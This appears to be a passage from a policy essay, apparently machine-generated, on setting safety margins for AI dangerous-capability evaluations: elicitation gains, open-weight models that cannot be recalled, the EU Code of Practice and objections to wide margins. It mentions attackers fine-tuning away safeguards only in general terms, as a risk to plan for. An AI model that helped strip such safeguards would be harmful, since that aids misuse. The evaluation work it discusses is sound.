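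Adding the allowances together is cautious because it assumes that bad luck, a well-funded attacker and rapid progress all coincide. But g is the least reliable number in the calculation. The best way to estimate it is to retest a model from last year on the same test with this year's methods. This fits the Code, which says the margin should take into account the historical accuracy of similar assessments.

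A steady rate of improvement doesn't allow for another discovery like reasoning training, so the company should also test early if something important changes, such as when someone publishes a scaffold that clearly beats the ones it used.

A score above 60% after these allowances doesn't establish that a model is dangerous, because 60% on a test is only a stand-in for some real ability. OpenAI points out that some of its evaluations can help rule out a capability but can't confirm it. A company whose model scores this high could bring in human experts, run a more realistic test or strengthen the safeguards before release.

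### Models with public weights

A company that runs a model on its own computers can add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model if a later test reveals a dangerous capability. Signatories to the Code must take such steps, up to a recall, if the risk becomes unacceptable. But nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, though testers can still warn those who might have to defend against an attack.

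For such a model, t in the formula has to cover the whole time that people might use it. Suppose the model in the example gains 0.41 from new methods in its first year, and that the gain halves each year after that. Even without allowing for luck or a larger budget, its score reaches 52% after one year, 57% after two, almost 60% after three and 61% after four. A company that considered only the first year would have released a model that crosses the threshold in its fourth year.

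While new models keep arriving, most people stop working on an old one long before they have found everything it can do. Attackers would also usually prefer a more capable model, so the old one's hidden abilities add little risk. If releases stalled, neither of these would limit the risk. The old model would remain one of the best that anyone could download, so its users would have no reason to switch, and each improvement they made would build on the last.

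Assessors should also assume that attackers will remove the safeguards. The Code calls for safeguards that withstand fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how the company distributes the model. OpenAI set a good precedent by trying to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as possible before releasing its weights, which tested roughly what a well-funded attacker would do. Poor elicitation does the most lasting harm when a model's weights are public. Yet the Future of Life Institute's list shows no elicitation for five models, and three of them have public weights: Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.6.

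Draft guidance on misuse from NIST, the US standards agency, points to a definition in a 2023 executive order, since revoked. The definition covered models that perform dangerously well and those that "could be easily modified" to do so. It therefore included unelicited capability, though the word "easily" doesn't specify how much effort the modification may take.

Under one of the Code's measures, a company can give assessors more time by keeping the weights private at first and offering the model only through its own servers. A company that did this for six months could see how quickly outsiders improved the model's results on harmless tasks, repeat the dangerous-capability tests with the outsiders' methods, and then decide whether to publish the weights. Researchers and small companies would have to wait six months for the weights, and a rival might publish a similar model in the meantime.

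Public weights also affect the security of other models. Signatories don't have to follow the Code's security rules for a model that is less capable than one anybody can download. The comparison is fair only if evaluators elicit both models' capabilities equally well. A public model that thousands of people have improved may score higher than a more capable private one that its developer tested for a month. The developer might then stop protecting weights from which an attacker could elicit much more capability.

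### Objections

Wide margins can make almost every model look dangerous. If the threshold is 60%, a company that allows for two gains like the one in the example would treat any score above 40% as a warning. If it allows for four, the warning level falls to 23%. Adding extra safeguards to every model that triggers a warning would block many legitimate users, and the company's staff might stop taking the warnings seriously.

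This is a good argument against very wide margins, but a company doesn't have to respond to every warning in the same way. A score inside the margin might lead to more tests and closer monitoring, and a score above the threshold to strict limits on access. The company should also report the measured score separately from the allowances. Otherwise readers can't tell a model that showed a dangerous ability from one whose developer couldn't rule it out.

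Another objection, which follows from Alfour's warning about measuring undiscovered abilities, is that publishing elicitation methods helps attackers. Existing rules partly address this. The AI Office normally receives companies' unredacted reports, while the public version can leave out details that would weaken safeguards. Anthropic may also redact its reports for public safety, but must acknowledge each redaction.

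However, secrecy makes the results harder to check, and GovAI complains that they are already hard to compare. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the budget, the number of attempts, the types of scaffold and the curve of score against effort, but to give the prompts and training data only to regulators and outside evaluators. The entries in the Future of Life Institute's list are like the details that would be published, and hardly anyone could use them to make a model more dangerous. The compromise doesn't solve the problem for general-purpose scaffolds, which companies sell because they make models more useful.

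Margins may also be unnecessary on some tasks, if reinforcement learning has already drawn out most of what models can do. Evaluators can test this by fine-tuning the model further and trying several new scaffolds. If the score barely rises, b should be close to zero and g is probably small. Hacking challenges suit this approach because a computer can grade them, which also makes them easy to train on. Planning a biological attack involves months of laboratory work that a computer can't grade, and the commenter who made this argument under Alfour's post excluded biological weapons from it. A company could therefore justify a narrow margin for hacking and still need a wide one for biology.
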